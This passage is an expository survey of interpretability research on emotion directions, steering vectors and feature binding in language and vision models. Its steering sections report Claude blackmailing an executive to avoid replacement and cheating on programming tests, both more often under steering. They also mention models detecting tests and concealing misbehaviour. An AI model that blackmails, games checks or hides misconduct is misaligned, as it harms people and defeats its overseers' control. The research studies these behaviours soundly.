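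Vocabulary could still explain the result despite the ban on emotion words, since a story about despair will tend to mention things like debts and evictions. Barenholtz tested the same procedure with ordinary word vectors, using another group's stories, which covered 12 emotions and were written to the same instructions. Averaging the vectors of a story's words identified its emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. So being able to read emotions from Claude's activations isn't by itself evidence of anything beyond word associations.

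A better test changes the meaning while leaving the words almost the same. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful. An average of the prompt's word vectors would barely change.

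The emotion directions are also arranged roughly as people rate emotions. The axis along which they vary most accounts for 26% of their variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Positions along it correlate at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The second axis accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. These axes resemble the evaluation and activity dimensions in Osgood's ratings of words. The researchers don't find this surprising and suspect that simple word embeddings would be arranged similarly, so they treat it as a basic check.

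The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a fictional character. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which a speaker's emotion was sometimes hidden or unrelated to the topic. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of its training data and didn't count the result as evidence of a lasting state.

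### What the emotion directions change

In the first steering experiment, the researchers tested Claude's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities. They turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and then added an emotion direction at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity's chance of beating an equally rated one would go from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion's reading had predicted Claude's preferences without steering.

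The researchers also tested whether emotions affect misbehaviour. In one scenario, Claude plays an assistant that reads in a company's emails that a new system will replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognized such scenarios as tests too often to blackmail anyone. Steering strengths are fractions of the activation vector's typical length:

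| Steering | Share of attempts with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperate, 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from desperate, 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards calm, 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from calm, 0.05 | 66% |

In a second set of experiments, Claude faced programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Raising the strength of the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to 0.1 increased how often Claude cheated on the programs' tests from about 5% to about 70%. Raising "calm" over the same range reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

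Not every emotion had such a regular effect. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which blackmail became less common. At 0.1, Claude was so furious in its writing that it told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Strong steering away from calm often had the same result. In both cases the blackmail rate fell because Claude did something else harmful instead, so the rate alone would be misleading.

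Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat like a person with the emotion, partly because of its internal representations of that emotion. They say their results don't show that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the functional comparison, because in animals and people an emotion reorganizes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's representations only modulate its output. The dispute is about what counts as an emotion, and both sides can accept that steering changes behaviour.

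### Desperation or a desperate situation

In a more direct challenge, Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the direction may represent a situation, such as having few options left, rather than an emotion. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction found using emotional stories would overlap with the direction for the situation.

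Steering with a direction can work even if the model doesn't use that direction, as long as it overlaps with one the model does use. Suppose later layers use the direction (1, 0) for "few options left" but don't use the "desperate" direction, (0.6, 0.8). Adding two units of the "desperate" direction still raises the value along "few options left" by 1.2. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction affects features the model uses, but not that researchers have named the direction correctly.

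Peiris points out that Claude often cheated when steered toward desperation without sounding desperate. A person can also act out of desperation while sounding composed, so this isn't decisive. Peiris also proposes a better test, using episodes in which a later Claude model concealed its misbehaviour. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features but had not reported how active the emotion directions were. If those directions were barely active while features for concealment were strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

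### When steering is unreliable

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each one, the steering vector was the average difference between the activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. For many behaviours the effect varied from one prompt to the next, and on some prompts steering made the behaviour less likely.

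Two measurements of the training examples predicted how reliable the steering would be. One was how closely the individual differences agreed in direction. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to the steering vector (1, 0), and so do (1, 2) and (1, −2). But the first two have a cosine of nearly 1 with that vector, while the other two have a cosine of only 0.45. The other measurement was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. But mislabelled or mixed examples could also make the differences disagree.

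Seven ways of phrasing the training prompts gave steering vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. A vector that successfully steers a behaviour is therefore not necessarily the model's only direction for it.

Steering can also fail by changing its target too little or other features too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the feature it targets, and selective if it leaves other features alone. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

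They tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the feature to leave alone was the number of "keys". Separate probes, trained on different sentences from those used for the interventions, checked what had changed. In the final layer, three of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
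|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches singular and plural, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Switching a feature to another value worked much better than removing it. AlterRep, which switches features, and INLP, which removes them, use the same linear classifiers, so the difference in their results comes from this difference in aim. No method was reliable at every layer. The linear switching method was best in layers 10 to 12, and nonlinear methods were best in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues therefore warn that evidence for linear features in a model's last layer may not apply to earlier ones. The study covers only two simple features in one early language model, and its scores for the interventions depend on probes, so any weakness in those probes affects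 the scores too.

### Two features for green

Dictionary features that look alike can also have different effects. In a May 2026 note, researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features that both seemed to represent green were active on the prompt. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The researchers explained the difference by looking at which later features each one connects to. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green", and the second connects to features for the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. The model uses the two features for different questions, so an experiment with only one prompt could wrongly suggest that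 the second has no effect.

To see whether connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. A score of 0 means that it always put the right one first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
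|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| Both, and the output tokens it promotes directly | 0.355 |

Features are usually named from the texts that activate them, but using those texts gave results barely better than guessing. Using connections improved the results, but most of the problem remained. Anthropic calls these findings preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

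The same note also reports an experiment on desperation and blackmail, this time in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of several features related to desperation, only one made the model blackmail someone when strengthened. That feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it.

### States a model never enters

Steering may also work by putting a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Removing grammatical number from "boy" is one example, because English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal did so badly because the resulting activation vector may match no possible input, so neither the model nor a probe has learned to process it.

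Large steering vectors carry the same risk. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models a network's usual activations as a curved region and assumes that the network's abilities decline as steering pushes its activations further outside that region. The distance at which this happens can depend on the direction. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced fluent, joyful text, while steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Three raters who didn't know the intended emotion still recognized it in both cases.

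*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes two combinations of model and task in which steering worked only with unnaturally long vectors. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own activations for the two tasks, and produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the real activations at all remaining layers. Steering with vectors of natural length did very little, and so did copying in the real activation at only one layer. In these cases, steering pushed the model towards the right answer without recreating the state in which it normally gives that answer.

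One control is to compare an edit with the model's normal variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 kept a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and stayed between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length, well within the range across ordinary prompts. Edits at the next token moved the activations about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption should have similar effects in both places.

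Another control is to add a random direction of the same length. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared emotion directions with random directions and with directions at right angles to the emotions. Only the emotion directions raised the probability of the intended emotion while lowering that of the others on average. Random directions are a weak control, though, because most of them probably have little effect. A direction for a related feature, such as the situation in Peiris's argument, would be a stricter one.

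The blackmail results pass some of these tests. Steering toward calm and toward desperation at the same strength had opposite effects, so general disruption can't explain both. The researchers also ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each without steering. Versions with higher "desperate" readings before Claude began its answer tended to produce more blackmail, although the match was imperfect. This link appears in the model's ordinary states, but it is only a correlation, and it would also appear if the model represented desperate situations instead of desperation.

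## What a sum of features leaves out when a scene has two objects

A high reading for "desperate" in Claude's activations doesn't show who is desperate, because the direction responds to Claude, the user and fictional characters alike. The same difficulty arises in much simpler cases. Suppose a single vector has to represent a picture of a red square and a blue triangle, and does so by adding up features:

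red + square + blue + triangle

A picture of a blue square and a red triangle has the same four features as a picture of a red square and a blue triangle, so it gets the same vector. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" also have the same sum. A plain sum records which properties are present but not which object has which. In psychology and neuroscience, keeping track of which properties belong to which object is called binding. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing such relations.

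One solution is to use a separate feature for every combination, such as "red square" or "dog as the one that bites". Eight colours and eight shapes would need 64 features instead of 16. Words and their positions in a sentence would need an enormous number, and what a network learned about "dog" in one position wouldn't carry over to another. Most proposals therefore build the combinations from reusable parts.

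### Keeping the dog apart from the man

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey these proposals. In the simplest, the network multiplies each participant's vector by a different matrix before adding:

vector = *A* × dog + *B* × man

Let dog be (1, 0) and man (0, 1). If *A* copies the biter's vector into the first two of four coordinates and *B* copies the vector of the one bitten into the last two, "the dog bit the man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "the man bit the dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The two slots could also share coordinates if *A* and *B* were random rotations of the same large space, because the two sets of features would then be nearly at right angles. Attention does something similar when it multiplies information from another word by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

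Other proposals spread the relation over several tokens. The vector at one word could include a pointer to the position of a related word. Or the network could add the same arbitrary tag to the vectors for "red" and "square" and a different tag to those for "blue" and "triangle".

### Multiplying a colour by a shape

Paul Smolensky, whose "subsymbols" were an early version of features, proposed tensor products in 1990. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table of every coordinate of one multiplied by every coordinate of the other. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and blue and triangle both (0, 1). Colours and shapes can share these numbers because colours determine the rows of the table and shapes the columns. Writing each row in its own brackets, the red square and blue triangle give:

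red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ triangle = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The other scene gives a different table:

blue ⊗ square + red ⊗ triangle = [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

We find the colour of the square by taking the dot product of each row with the square's vector, (1, 0), a step called unbinding. The first table gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue.

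If the shapes' vectors overlap, unbinding needs a separate set of vectors. Suppose the triangle's vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The first scene becomes [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and reading it with the square's own vector gives (1, 0.6), a mixture of red and blue. Reading it with (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is red. The vector (1, −0.75) is also the probe that recovered the tiger's speed from the same two directions.

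The drawback is that the table can get very large. Binding two vectors of 1,000 coordinates takes a million numbers, and binding a third such vector takes a billion. The table is smaller if one side has only a few possible values. Three coordinates are enough to distinguish subject, verb and object exactly, so a 1,000-coordinate word vector would need a table of 3,000 numbers. A network can also compress the table into a shorter vector, but reading it then introduces some error.

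### Matching tags in language models

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence of tags. They gave LLaMA models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They hypothesized that the model adds one tag to its vectors for Alice and France and another to its vectors for Bob and Thailand, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

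To test it, they averaged the difference between the activations for second and first countries over 500 samples. The countries themselves should average out, leaving the difference between the tags. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, and used the same method for the people. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter model's answers still matched the original text:

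| Tags swapped | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' | 0% | 3% |
| People's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reverses the answers, and swapping both restores them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags are also fairly general. With three people, tags taken from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. But tags from a task with longer answers gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

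A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), complicates this account. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Finding an item by its place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle, where the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One uses the word bound to the answer, and the other points directly to the answer.

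This account still uses addition, since the vector at "France" is roughly the vector for France plus a tag. But the fact that Alice lives in Paris depends on a match between vectors at different words, so no single vector contains it, and adding those vectors together would lose it.

### Which shape is red?

CLIP, an image–text model from OpenAI, matches images with captions by compressing each image into one vector and each caption into another, then comparing the two by their cosine. It therefore can't spread a scene over several vectors when it does this matching. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, had CLIP choose between a correct caption and one with the objects' properties swapped. On three sets of artificial scenes, it was right 50–56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

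Yet linear probes on the image vectors alone identified the property of a given object with 95–99% accuracy, and probes on the caption vectors reached 99–100%, even for pairings absent from their training data. The caption result is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests, because probes still reached 85% on captions and 66% on images with encoders trained only to recognize which properties were present. Better evidence is that multiplying CLIP's caption vectors by one trained matrix raised its accuracy at choosing captions to 94–97%. Much of the information was therefore present, but in a different form for images and text.

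*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains how a sum can contain this information. In CLIP, the vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its two objects' vectors, and each object's vector contains more than its colour and shape components. Sums of colour and shape vectors explained up to 84% of the variance in caption vectors, while sums of whole-object vectors explained up to 92%. This difference is small but important, because after the researchers subtracted the colour and shape components, probes could hardly recognize individual properties but still identified the objects with 99% accuracy in captions and 85% in images.

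The part specific to each combination seems to follow no simple rule. Networks trained to predict CLIP's image vectors from lists of properties never exceeded 20% accuracy on objects they hadn't seen. This may be why images and captions don't match, since each encoder has in effect memorized its own vectors for combinations. Uselis and colleagues then trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes. These models recognized new combinations almost perfectly when the training data included enough of them. A sum of the properties' vectors couldn't account for this success unless it also included products of those vectors.

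Products also appear in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave DINOv2, an image model, pictures of 18 coloured shapes, and measured how much its activations reveal about which objects are present, beyond what follows from knowing the colours and shapes:

| Vectors | Probe | Share of binding information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One summary vector | Linear | 0.8% |
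| One summary vector | Quadratic | 37.9% |
| One summary vector | Deep network | 42.4% |
| Vectors for all parts of the image | Attention, then quadratic | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply coordinates, and one that only multiplied a reading for colour by a reading for shape did nearly as well as a less restricted version. The result for linear probes looks very different from CLIP's, but these pictures had 18 objects instead of two. In CLIP, the accuracy of linear probes on images also fell as the number of objects grew, from about 90% with two to about 60% with many.

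The last row suggests an easier solution, which is to keep objects in separate vectors and deal with them one at a time. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) report in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that training vision-language models to point to objects by giving their coordinates eliminated binding errors on the tasks they studied.

### Fillers and roles

In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), proposed tensor products as a more general account than the linear representation hypothesis. In "the dog bit the man", "dog" is a filler and "subject" is its role. They suggest that an activation vector has this form:

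activation vector ≈ *W* × (dog ⊗ subject + bit ⊗ verb + man ⊗ object) + constant

The matrix *W* turns the table into a vector with as many entries as the network's activation vector. To test the account, researchers specified the fillers and roles by hand, then trained the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and the constant to reproduce a network's activations.

They began with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-token sequences. The formula explained 94% of the variance on average. When they gave a network the formula's vector in place of its own, it still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time. They then tested the formula on sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained 90–94% of the variance in three models designed to produce sentence vectors. In three ordinary language models, where they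 used the vector at the full stop, the formula explained only 64–74%.

This formula is still a sum, although it is meant as a wider account. Multiplying out the brackets gives one vector for "dog as subject", one for "bit as verb" and one for "man as object". You can keep the linear representation hypothesis if you count each pair as a feature. The formula adds a rule relating the pairs: a given role applies the same matrix to every filler, as in the first proposal for the dog and the man.

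Both accounts can therefore fit familiar pairs well, so telling them apart requires new pairs. Zhang and McCoy held out every sentence in which any of seven nouns was the subject or any of seven others was the object. In the sentence-vector models, the formula explained 95% of the variance on those sentences, compared with 97% on ordinary test sentences. A list of unrelated pair vectors would have no entry for the held-out pairs.

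The formula also covers the onion representation, in which a small recurrent network encodes a token's position in the size of its vector. The roles are single numbers, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each role is a multiple of the others, so no weighted sum can separate them. A network can therefore have filler–role structure without its features being linearly readable.

In a related paper, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested whether a language model uses such structure. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, they replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input, at every layer, with vectors computed from a similar formula. The model's behaviour on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks stayed largely the same. Changing the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" also made the model behave as if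 the lawyer were the clever one.

Both papers rely on artificial inputs with a known structure. The name given to a role may also be misleading. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the "subject" role could just mean "second word". When McCoy and colleagues used more varied sentences, roles based on word order fitted the vectors at full stops much better than grammatical roles did.

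### One feature in several directions

If networks bind features in these ways, a search for features may find too many. Suppose the vector at each word contains the word's own features plus a transformed copy of the previous word's:

vector = current word + *A* × previous word

Danger now has two directions, "danger" for the current word and *A* × "danger" for the previous one. A sparse autoencoder would probably list both without showing that they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Echo features could also explain why some directions are good for reading a feature but bad for steering. A probe trained at the word after "tiger" might find the echo, but strengthening it would have little effect if the model's next word depends mainly on how dangerous the current word is.

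Tensor products could create even more directions. A thousand features have a million possible ordered pairs, most of them too rare for an autoencoder to learn. A tag, by contrast, links two items only within a given text, so reading the passages that activate it wouldn't reveal a consistent meaning.

These are predictions from idealized models, and the evidence from real dictionaries is only suggestive. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Zhang and McCoy found that autoencoder features often matched pairs such as "linguist as subject", but they compared the features only with such pairs, so they couldn't have identified a feature for linguists in any role. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that turns many features into their apparent duplicates, which would be a stronger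 test. The two "green" features that affected different answers in Anthropic's experiment would be worth including in that test.

### The pet fish problem

Combining concepts can be difficult even with only one object. In *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts* (1981), Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. They were criticizing a rule from fuzzy logic under which a thing fits a combination only as well as it fits the worse-fitting part. If a guppy scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, it can score at most 0.5 as a pet fish.

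Adding vectors avoids this particular problem. If pet is (1, 0), fish is (0, 1) and guppy is (0.7, 0.7), the guppy has a cosine of 0.71 with each concept but 1 with their sum. The trouble comes when we look at individual features. Here are some made-up strengths:

| Feature | Typical pet | Typical fish | Average of the two | Typical pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Swims | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
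| Lives in a bowl | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Averaging a typical pet and a typical fish gives a half-furry animal that swims a little and probably doesn't live in a bowl. In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (1996), Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued more broadly that concepts can't be sets of typical features. Because people who understand "pet" and "fish" can understand "pet fish", Fodor and Lepore reasoned that concepts must combine systematically, which typical features don't. The same argument would apply to a concept of a tiger made of "fast" and "lethal".

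In reply, several researchers have proposed better rules than averaging. Smith, Osherson and colleagues suggested in 1988 that "red" in "red apple" changes only the apple's colour and gives colour more weight. That works less well for "pet", which affects many features. James Hampton proposed that people pool the features of both concepts and drop those that conflict, which would remove the pet's fur. But no rule that uses only the typical features of pets and fish would predict that pet fish live in bowls. Jesse Prinz replied that people remember the bowl from pet fish they have seen, and need to work out typical features only for unfamiliar combinations. Osherson and Smith considered separating a concept's core, which determines what it applies to, from its typical features. On that view, a pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish, however unusual.

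A language model can use both rules and memory. Under the additive claim, feature strengths can depend on the input in nonlinear ways, so when a model reads "fish" after "pet", its layers could lower "furry" and raise "lives in a bowl". The resulting vector could still be a sum of feature directions, with the strengths in the table's last column. The pet fish is therefore a counterexample to adding fixed vectors for "pet" and "fish", but not to describing the model's vector for a pet fish as a sum of features. The sum doesn't explain why "lives in a bowl" is strong. To explain that, researchers would have to study how the layers compute the strengths.
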